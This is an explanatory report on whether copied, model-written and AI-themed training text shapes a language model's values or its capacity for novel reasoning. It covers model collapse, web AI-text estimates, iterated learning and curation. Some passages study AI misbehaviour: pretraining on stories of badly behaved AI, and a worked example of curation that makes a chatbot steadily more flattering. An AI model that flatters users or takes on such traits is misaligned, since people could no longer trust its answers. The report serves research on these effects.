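# Whether derivative and self-referential training data shapes a language model's values or its capacity for novel reasoning

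## What counts as derivative data, values and novel reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what a model can learn this way: that dahlias are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and, after enough sentences that call professors "he", that a professor is a "he". The model learns facts, reasoning and prejudices through the same process. Some of the training corpus (the text a developer assembles to train the model) records things that people observed, worked out or made up. Some of it copies, summarises or discusses other text, and a growing part comes from earlier language models.

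Suppose a developer trains one model on each of two corpora of equal size. The first consists mostly of original work, such as laboratory reports, court testimony, novels, proofs and letters. The second contains a much smaller stock of the same material, and the rest is copies, paraphrases and reviews of it, along with reaction posts and model output. Would the two models differ in what they favour or avoid, or in what they can work out beyond the text in their corpus? Both questions are hard to test because "derivative", "values" and "novel" each cover several things.

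### How a model learns from text

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow, which they simplify to four words. Training then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows. The numbers below use natural logarithms.

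| Next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The loss is small if the text continues with "all" and three times as large if it continues with "that". In the second case, training changes the network's weights more strongly to make "that" more likely next time. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the word that comes next.

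Validation loss is the same quantity averaged over text that the developer has kept out of training. If the model gives three successive words of that text probabilities of 0.44, 0.15 and 0.08, the average loss is 1.75, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely words. The result depends on which text the developer sets aside. A model trained mainly on film reviews may predict unseen film reviews very well and laboratory notebooks badly. A fair comparison of two corpora therefore needs both models to be tested on the same validation text, divided into tokens in the same way.

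Language models are trained in stages of very unequal size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the models. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens that the team selected to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training data at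 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total.

These boundaries are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, can happen long after the model's release. Derivative material can enter at any of these points. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included synthetic examples with long worked solutions in their fine-tuning data.

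### Repetition, model output and text about AI

The plainest sense of "derivative" is repetition of the same content, which ranges from exact duplicates through paraphrase and summary to commentary, though commentary usually adds something of its own. A document that occurs a hundred times in a corpus contributes a hundred times to the training loss, and in a corpus of fixed size it also takes the place of ninety-nine others. Ettinger and colleagues built software to remove duplicates from trillions of tokens, then repeated the documents that their quality scores ranked highly, so some repetition in a finished corpus is deliberate. Software that looks for matching strings of words will miss much of what a human reader would call derivative, such as the tenth news story written from one press release.

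A corpus can also contain language model output, which developers either generate for training or collect when they crawl the web. Papers define such synthetic data differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on the vocabulary of this field, reserves the term for data sampled from a generative model. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) counts any training data whose distribution deviates from that of real data. A theorem about synthetic data in this wider sense could therefore also cover human writing from a skewed source.

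Model output differs from a copy of existing text partly because of how it is sampled. Software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and developers commonly use a setting called temperature to make likely words even likelier. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of "that" from 8 to 2 per cent, and a temperature of 0.1 cuts it almost to zero. Unusual continuations therefore become rarer before the text is added to any corpus. When successive models train on one another's output, these losses can accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. Rephrased data, in which a model rewrites existing documents, falls between a copy and ordinary model output because its content comes from the original document and its wording from the model.

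"Self-referential" can also describe text about AI systems in an AI system's training data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, or characters with traits and habits, based on the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training data. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the assistant that users meet. Since the assistant is itself an AI, stories and essays about AI could supply some of its traits. If so, the content of those texts matters, whether a person or a model wrote them. To test this idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) with varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

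These properties can occur separately or together. A novelist's original story about a scheming ship's computer is self-referential for a language model but not derivative. Ten thousand copies of a bread recipe are highly derivative and don't mention AI. A chatbot's description of its own nature, once users have pasted it across hundreds of websites, combines repetition, model output and AI as a subject. Researchers test the effects of repetition by duplicating documents, of model output by training on generated text, and of subject matter by varying the amount of writing about AI, so a finding about one property is at most a hint about the others.

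### Values as dispositions

"Values" here means a model's behavioural tendencies to favour or avoid certain things across many situations. Researchers who measure such tendencies often call them propensities, a word that *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as more flexible and less loaded than "alignment".

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set propensities against capabilities and give the difference a mathematical form. More of a capability never hurts, so the probability of success on a task rises steadily with ability:

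P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the probability changes, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can lead to failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit l and one that falls at an upper limit u:

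P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula θ is the strength of the tendency, and the result is highest in an ideal band in the middle and falls on either side. One of their test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the $30 option, which has the highest average payoff.

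The two are easy to confuse on the same item, because a model that cannot multiply 500 by 0.01 may also choose the gamble, even if it has no tendency to take risks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore kept their items easy, so that wrong answers would reflect tendencies more than lack of skill. The precaution matters for the two imaginary corpora, because otherwise one that weakened a model's arithmetic could appear to have changed its values.

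A single answer is also poor evidence of a disposition, because generation involves chance and a model can answer the same question differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks whether models have a stable core of values or vary randomly, and one of its tests repeats each query five times under fixed settings. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) sets a broader standard, requiring agreement across paraphrases of a question, different uses, translations and related questions within a topic. Even this consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good values, since a model could be consistently cruel.

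Values are also harder to define for base models. Marks and colleagues warn against attributing values to the network itself, and think it makes more sense to attribute them to the characters in its text. A base model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally fluently. Asking about its values therefore means asking how likely various characters are under a given prompt, so a test has to specify the prompt.

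### Grades of novelty

Novel reasoning means reaching a correct or useful result that is neither in the training data nor a close variant of something there. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes at length, distinguishes combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways from exploring a space of possibilities and from changing the rules of that space. This report starts from her distinction and uses three grades of novelty.

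The most modest kind of novel reasoning is a new combination of known parts. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) uses the example of a pun about spies wearing sneakers. Anyone who knows about spies, shoes and sneaking has all the parts, but making the pun requires finding the word that joins them.

A more demanding grade of novel reasoning is applying a known method to a problem the model has not seen. Examples range from long multiplication of two numbers that no document has ever multiplied to using an established theorem on an open question. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of mathematical manuscripts written by OpenAI's models, groups new combinations and new applications together. This section separates them because they call for different experiments. A test of combination leaves certain pairings out of the training data but keeps each part, while a test of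 application leaves out a whole class of problems but keeps the method.

The highest grade is a new concept. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give "number", "negative numbers" and "entropy" as historical examples, and propose two conditions that a new concept should meet for a family of tasks. First, its definition and the solutions that use it must together be shorter than the solutions without it. Second, at least some tasks that could not be solved within a fixed amount of search must become solvable within that amount. In a thought experiment, they ask whether a model that has never trained on mathematics, on seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, would form the concept of number and keep it for later use.

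An answer that invents a concept is difficult to score. People can tell whether a pun works, and a checker can verify a proof, but a concept's worth may only become clear after years of use on problems that nobody could state beforehand. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. Because of it, controlled experiments can examine combination and application far more easily than the invention of concepts.

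Whether a result is novel also depends on what it is compared with. Boden distinguishes what is new to the mind that produces it from what is new in history, and *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) applies this distinction to language models. Xie uses "new" in the historical sense, but only relative to the literature that the survey examined. Because this report asks about the effects of training data, the right comparison is with what the model was trained on. A model may have reasoned its way to a result that is in every textbook, provided that its corpus included none of those textbooks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests applying this comparison by training a model only on the mathematics known up to some date and checking its discoveries against what humans found.

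### What would settle the question

A measure of average quality can miss changes in the tail, the rare words, facts, styles and ideas in a body of text. Suppose that 95 words in every 100 are common and 5 are rare. Model A gives each common word a probability of 0.50 where it occurs and each rare word 0.10, for an average loss of 0.774. Model B gives them 0.52 and 0.05, for an average of 0.771. Model B has the lower validation loss, although it gives the rare words half the probability that Model A does. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions of model collapse, including one that counts any rise in average error and another that counts the under-representation of rare cases. The distinction could matter for both values and reasoning, because a minority moral tradition or a seldom-used method of proof accounts for few of the words in a corpus, and its disappearance would barely change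 the average.

A difference between two base models may disappear once both have gone through the same post-training, and users of the finished assistants would then never encounter it. An effect should be called lasting only if it remains after post-training, and preferably after later fine-tuning too.

The most direct test would compare models that differ only in the composition of their training data, with the same architecture, number of training tokens and post-training recipe. Researchers would train several copies of each model to measure how much the results vary by chance. They would test values across many situations and phrasings, and test reasoning on problems with no close match in either corpus.

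The effect of derivativeness is hard to isolate in an experiment. Replacing original documents with copies, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, increases repetition but also reduces distinct information. Adding the copies to the originals preserves that information but lengthens training. Commentary also tends to cover different subjects from original work (for example, there are more posts about films than about soil chemistry), so researchers have to match topics too.

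Test questions often circulate on the web and end up in training data, where they inflate scores, so researchers need access to the corpus to check for close matches. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the pretraining data, limit this kind of research. Training is also expensive. Their model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 processors, which costs $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Training a matched pair of models would cost twice as much, which helps explain why researchers often train much smaller models or add a modest amount of data to an existing one.

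## How much of the training text is copied or model-written

Few developers publish their training data, so most estimates of its contents start from the public web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the web regularly since 2008 and publishes the results. Developers filter this archive into training corpora, so a count of its model-written pages describes pretraining data before filtering.

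*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026. The sample included pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text. The paper estimates that 23.6 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

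The growth in AI text was uneven. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how widely linked those domains are. In the top tier, about 900 domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text. In the lowest tier, which holds nine-tenths of all domains, 27.5 per cent did. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, accounted for about four-fifths of the total increase. AI text appeared on 32.8 per cent of pages only in English and 17.0 per cent of pages with no English. It appeared on 29.5 per cent of pages on .com domains and about 6 per cent of those on .edu and .gov. Developers who draw on different parts of the same archive could therefore end up with very different amounts of AI text.

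### Why detector error matters

Detectors infer authorship from statistical patterns in the text, and they flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. Open Pangram, the main detector in this study, flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. On RAID, a benchmark of texts with known authorship, it detected 72 per cent of the AI-generated English. The table applies these rates to 10,000 imaginary pages.

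| | If 2% of pages are AI-written | If 30% of pages are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages flagged | 144 of 200 | 2,160 of 3,000 |
| Human pages flagged | 441 of 9,800 | 315 of 7,000 |
| Share of all pages flagged | 5.9% | 24.8% |

When AI text is rare, the share of pages the detector flags is nearly three times the true share, and three-quarters of its flags are wrong. As AI text becomes common, missed pages come to outnumber false alarms, so the flagged share is too low. In this example, the true share rises by 28 points, but the flagged share rises by only 19.

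With known error rates, simple arithmetic recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the first column this gives (0.0585 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 2 per cent. But the rates vary with the kind of page. Open Pangram flagged 28.5 per cent of early pages that mixed English with another language, and it caught only 36 per cent of AI text in a benchmark of other languages. Visokay and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian model that estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together, using 30 snapshots made before 2022 for false positives and labelled benchmarks for missed text. A newer commercial detector from Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 early pages, and none of the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, which supports the assumption that flags on early pages are mistakes.

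The model's 95 per cent credible interval for August 2026 is 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, which understates the real uncertainty. Nobody has a labelled sample of web pages from 2026, so the model has to assume how the detectors' error rates have changed since 2022. Assuming they changed once, the estimate stays between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent across fifteen versions of the model. Assuming they never changed, it is 27.7 per cent, but that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift gradually and got figures between 9 and 22 per cent, with about as good a fit. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to independently check the results on English pages, but it did no better than chance on some groups of pages. "About a quarter" is a reasonable central estimate, but it depends heavily on one detector. The higher share on less-linked domains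 is more certain because it appeared in all fifteen versions.

### New pages and all pages

Studies of newly published text usually report higher figures. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the earliest saved copies of English pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35 per cent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing firm, averaged the results of three detectors in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). It put the AI share of new online articles at 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 48 per cent after two years and roughly 50 per cent since early 2025. The firm's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), used only one detector, which flagged 4.2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated,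 and its estimates were 3.3 points higher on average.

Newspapers use less AI text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025. About 9 per cent were partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher in small local outlets and on subjects such as the weather.

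The AI-written share of all web pages can be lower than the share of new pages because the web keeps its old pages. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-written, the AI share of the whole is 8.3 per cent after one year, 14.3 per cent after two and 18.8 per cent after three, while the share among new pages stays at 50 per cent. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured both shares in one sample for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed signs of AI authorship, but among pages dated after ChatGPT's release the share was 35 per cent. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset.

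| Source | Text counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
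| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% |

Two of these results are hard to reconcile with those of Visokay and colleagues. A plateau like Graphite's cannot by itself explain faster growth since 2025, because the overall share in the imaginary web above rises more slowly each year (by 8.3, 6.0 and then 4.5 points). Graphite counts only articles, and the extra growth may come from other pages, such as those of small businesses, or from owners who rewrite old pages with AI. Pew's figure for English pages is also much lower, at 10 per cent against 32.8 per cent. Visokay and colleagues attribute the gap to their exclusion of pages with little text, but by their own calculation, including those pages would still give 13 to 19 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may be because Pew used the same open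 detector with settings that flagged only about 1 per cent of early pages, and did not correct for missed text.

All five groups used a Pangram detector, alone or with other detectors, so a blind spot shared by Pangram's detectors could affect all of their results.

### Whether the web has become more uniform

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the range of ideas on the web shrinks as AI text spreads. They converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and averaged the similarity between pairs of pages in each month's sample. Months with more AI text had more similar pages (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). The average similarity among AI pages was 0.0701, 33 per cent higher than the 0.0526 among other pages.

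This is some evidence of lower semantic diversity, but the effect on the web as a whole may be small. If 35 per cent of pages are AI-written, about 12 per cent of pairs consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs are as dissimilar as human pairs, the average similarity across all pairs would rise by about 4 per cent. The monthly correlation could also reflect other changes between 2022 and 2025, including changes in the subjects people published about. An average over pairs is also a poor measure of whether rare ideas have disappeared.

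The same study found no significant change in factual accuracy, how far files could be compressed or how similar writing styles were. But some individual habits have clearly spread. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023. Most of the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* found that AI text had a less varied vocabulary than human writing, but more than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

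### Copies and machine translations

Web text was already repetitive long before chatbots. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl. About 3 per cent of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates of others, as were nearly 14 per cent in RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

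Software typically finds near-duplicates by breaking each document into short overlapping sequences of words and comparing the sets. If two documents have 100 distinct sequences each and share 90, they have 110 distinct sequences between them and an overlap of 90/110, or about 82 per cent. A developer who removes one document from every pair with an overlap above 80 per cent would delete one of these. Paraphrases and translations share few sequences with their originals, so the software misses them, and deduplication figures give only a lower bound on how derivative a corpus is.

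*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translations made up a large fraction of the web text in languages with little text online, and that much of this text seemed to come from poor English originals. The paper examined 6.4 billion web sentences with known translations, and 57 per cent of them had versions in at least three languages. The quality of these translations was low enough to suggest that machines had made them. The collection left out sentences without translations, so 57 per cent is not a share of the whole web.

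### Synthetic text that developers add

Developers also use models to generate training text, and some disclose how much. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes in unusual detail a pretraining mixture of about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40 per cent of the tokens, model-written versions of web pages 15 per cent, and ordinary web text another 15 per cent. The synthetic 40 per cent came from only about 290 billion distinct tokens, each used nearly 14 times in training.

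Later reports are less exact. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, including "trillions" written by earlier Qwen models in forms such as textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. Two trillion would be 6 per cent of the corpus, and ten trillion would be 28 per cent. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. It had a model rephrase documents rich in facts, up to twice each, instead of repeating the same wording many times.

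These amounts show that developers can choose to pretrain on a large share of synthetic text. A developer who generates text can select the source documents, vary the instructions and discard wrong answers, whereas AI text from a web crawl comes with no record of how it was made. Counting both as "synthetic data" in a single total would hide differences that may matter for models trained on them.

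### From web pages to training tokens

If a quarter of pages contain AI text, the AI share of training tokens can still be higher or lower, because a quality filter may keep AI and human pages at different rates. Suppose that 24 of every 100 pages contain AI text and that the filter keeps 20 per cent of human pages but only 10 per cent of AI pages. The AI share of the filtered pages falls to 14 per cent. If the filter instead favours fluent, well-organised prose and keeps 30 per cent of AI pages, their share rises to 32 per cent. The developer may not know which has happened.

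Page length raises AI text's share of tokens. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30 per cent of pages with 300 words or more and on 15 per cent of the shortest, and long pages contribute more tokens. Publishers' restrictions may also raise the share, because popular sites are more likely to restrict AI crawlers and may well contain less AI text. According to figures cited in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), about 25 per cent of the thousand most popular websites restrict these crawlers, compared with about 10 per cent of the top million. Older snapshots lower the share, since a corpus that pools text from 2019 onwards contains many pages that predate chatbots. Including books, scientific papers and code also changes it.

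Prevalence also doesn't measure effect. Visokay and colleagues count an essay polished by a chatbot and an advertisement written entirely by one alike, though the essay may contain original observations and the advertisement none. Copied text is just as varied, since the repeated passage may be a proof or a rumour.

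## What theory predicts about learning from copies

Theory can show how copied and model-written text would affect a model under stated assumptions. Most of it describes a chain in which each model trains on the previous model's output. It treats a model as a probability distribution estimated from one sample and then used to produce the next.

### How rare items disappear

The simplest model used to study learning from copies counts how often each item occurs in its training sample and reproduces those frequencies. Suppose that an item (a word, a fact or a method of proof) has a probability of 1/1000 and that the sample consists of 1,000 independent draws. The probability that the sample misses the item is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the sample misses the item, the model gives it a probability of zero and never produces it, so a later model that learns only from this output cannot learn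 it.

If the item survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. The chance of loss rises to 53 per cent over two generations and 84 per cent over ten. Averaged over many chains of copies, the item's frequency stays at 1/1000, because after ten generations it is about six times as common in the few chains where it survives. Plain copying is therefore not biased against rare items, but an item whose frequency reaches zero stays at zero. The risk of loss depends on how often the item is expected to occur in the sample. An item expected to occur ten times has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent.

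If each generation were a sample of 1,000 draws from the previous one, a corpus of 1,000 equally common items would keep about 630 of them after one generation and 160 after ten. Getting down to a single item would take roughly 2,000 generations on average. Losses in the tail begin with the first generation, but the time to total collapse grows with the size of the sample. *Position* stresses this difference in timescale and argues that, at the scale of the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

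Something similar happens to a quantity that varies continuously, such as how strongly people hold an opinion. Suppose that it follows a normal distribution, and that each generation estimates the mean and variance from n samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the sample most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate tends to be too small. On average:

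expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 generations, and the standard deviation is 61 per cent of its original size. Values at least three original standard deviations from the mean would fall from 1 in 370 cases to about 1 in 1.4 million, even if the mean had not moved.

*Position* analyses a version that divides by n − 1 instead of n. This stops the variance from shrinking on average, but it still shrinks in a typical chain. After 100 generations, half of all chains would have less than about 36 per cent of the original variance, while a few chains with very large variance keep the average up. The mean also drifts, typically by about one original standard deviation over that time. The paper shows that, in the long run, this drift makes the expected distance from the original distribution grow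 without limit.

Unlike a model that only counts, a neural network can combine familiar parts, so it gives some probability to sentences it has never seen. A rare phrase missing from the sample may therefore reappear, but a fact that left no trace there is much harder to recover.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In these chains, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when the old data stay in the training set. They analyze linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns the weights from T real examples whose answers contain random noise. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions, plus fresh noise, and the next model trains on the relabeled examples.

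If each new set of labels replaces the last, every generation adds its own noise to the noise it has inherited. For n generations, d inputs and noise of variance σ²:

error with replacement = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the sets accumulate, the set that arrives at generation i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point. Its noise therefore has 1/i of the effect on the weights and 1/i² of the effect on squared error:

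error with accumulation = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which each model gets as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

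| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount of new output | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large with replacement and 55 per cent larger with accumulation. The middle column shows that the extra quantity of data explains only part of the benefit and that the originals also matter. The case is pessimistic in one respect, since no new real data are ever added.

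Rare features can disappear even when average error is bounded. When the same team trained image models on a growing set of face images, the later models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories.

### When the generator cuts off the tail

Low sampling temperature, like chance, causes tail loss, and a common setting called top-p sampling removes the least likely words altogether. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how such cuts change scaling laws, the regular relationships between the amount of training data and a model's error.

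They start from a power law, in which the item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^−β. Each item can stand for a fact or a skill, and their simplest learner answers correctly only if the item occurred in its training data. If a generator never produces items beyond rank k, a learner trained on T of its samples has an error on real data of roughly:

error ≈ T^−(β−1)/β + k^−(β−1)

The first term falls as training data increase. The second doesn't depend on T at all, so more output from the same generator eventually stops helping. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, this happens at around 32,000 samples. Under the same assumptions, and leaving out constant factors, the errors are:

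| Training samples | All real | All generated | 2% real, 98% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

A small share of real data helps the learner recover, but only after a long delay (about 1.6 million samples in this case). Its error then falls as if it had trained on the real samples alone. Generated data can also help while real data are scarce. Adding 30,000 generated samples to 1,000 real ones would cut the error from 0.10 to about 0.06. Restoring the tail directly with extra real data is harder, because those data have to start close to where the generator's tail ends. Collecting only the rarest items would leave a gap.

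Full recovery also requires each question to have one right answer, as in arithmetic. In ordinary text, several continuations are possible, and the model must learn their proportions. A model trained on a mixture of real and generated text learns the mixture's proportions, so its error cannot fall below the difference between the mixture and real text. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect recovery of rare facts, which a few real documents can restore, than of minority moral views, whose frequency is part of what the model should learn.

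### What a long chain converges on

Cognitive scientists study a similar process in people called iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible language before the learner hears any speech. The learner updates these probabilities based on what the previous speaker says, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner. As long as the chain can move between all the languages, the probability that a late learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

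Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and each learner hears one utterance from the previous speaker, which correctly indicates that speaker's language 90 per cent of the time. If the first person speaks the less probable language, the next has a 28 per cent chance of speaking the more probable one. That chance rises to 65 per cent after five steps and 70 per cent after ten. If utterances are 99 per cent reliable, the change takes about a hundred steps but still ends at 70 per cent. The chain settles at the prior because the prior influences every learner, while the first speaker's language directly influences only the first learner.

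The outcome differs if learners always choose the most probable language. When utterances are 90 per cent reliable, everyone adopts whichever language they hear evidence for, and the two languages end up equally common. At 65 per cent, the prior always outweighs the evidence and everyone speaks the favoured language. A modest bias can therefore disappear or become universal, depending on how much information passes between generations.

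The prediction has some experimental support. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn a mathematical relationship from the answers of earlier participants, and these chains of learners converged on the relationships people find easiest to learn. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that this took one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain began with.

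Griffiths and Kalish define the prior as everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including what the learner knows from other data, and they warn against treating it as innate. For a language model, it would include the network's design, the training algorithm and, if each generation starts from the same pretrained model, whatever that model has already learned. If the theorem applied, a long chain of models would gradually lose the original authors' values and take on those that the training process favours, though the theorem doesn't predict what those would be. Guo and colleagues call the link between iterated learning and language models a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. The proof also assumes that each learner learns only from the previous one, so it no longer applies if new human writing is added at every step.

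### How selection brings in preferences

People seldom publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when the next model trains on these choices. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x), the reward, measures how much users like it. With a large number of outputs to choose from, each round changes the model's distribution p as follows:

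new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old outputs)

If 10 per cent of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and people who see one flattering and one blunt reply are twice as likely to post the flattering one, then models trained on the posted replies will become more flattering with each round of posting and training. When people have many replies to choose from, the odds of flattery double every round, so flattering replies make up 78 per cent of the total after five rounds and 99 per cent after ten. When people choose between only two replies, the shares are 34 and 73 per cent. The training data contains no ratings or rejected replies, so the models learn the preference entirely from what people chose to post.

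After t rounds of selection, the formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard post-training method, raises the reward r(x) while penalising departures from the original model, and it leads to the same distribution when the penalty has strength 1/t. Developers who train on popular output may therefore be training on the preferences of whoever made it popular.

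This is a clear theoretical mechanism by which derivative data could shape a model's values. It doesn't require model-written text, since readers who repost one kind of human writing twice as often as another change the proportions of a corpus in much the same way. Deduplication would only partly correct this.

Selection can also spread traits that nobody chose. In one image experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that a classifier recognised most confidently, without favouring any subject. The mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Ferbach and colleagues also note that the people who select such data are mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, so their preferences may not be widely shared.

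Original data limit this drift. In the flattery example with two replies, the share of flattering replies settles at about 14 per cent if half of each training set is original, and at 43 per cent if only a fifth is. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move from the original distribution. It holds when selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from (so less than a quarter for four outputs). The protection may be weaker when the selectors are malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data when training image models did not protect them against malicious selection.

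### The limit on information

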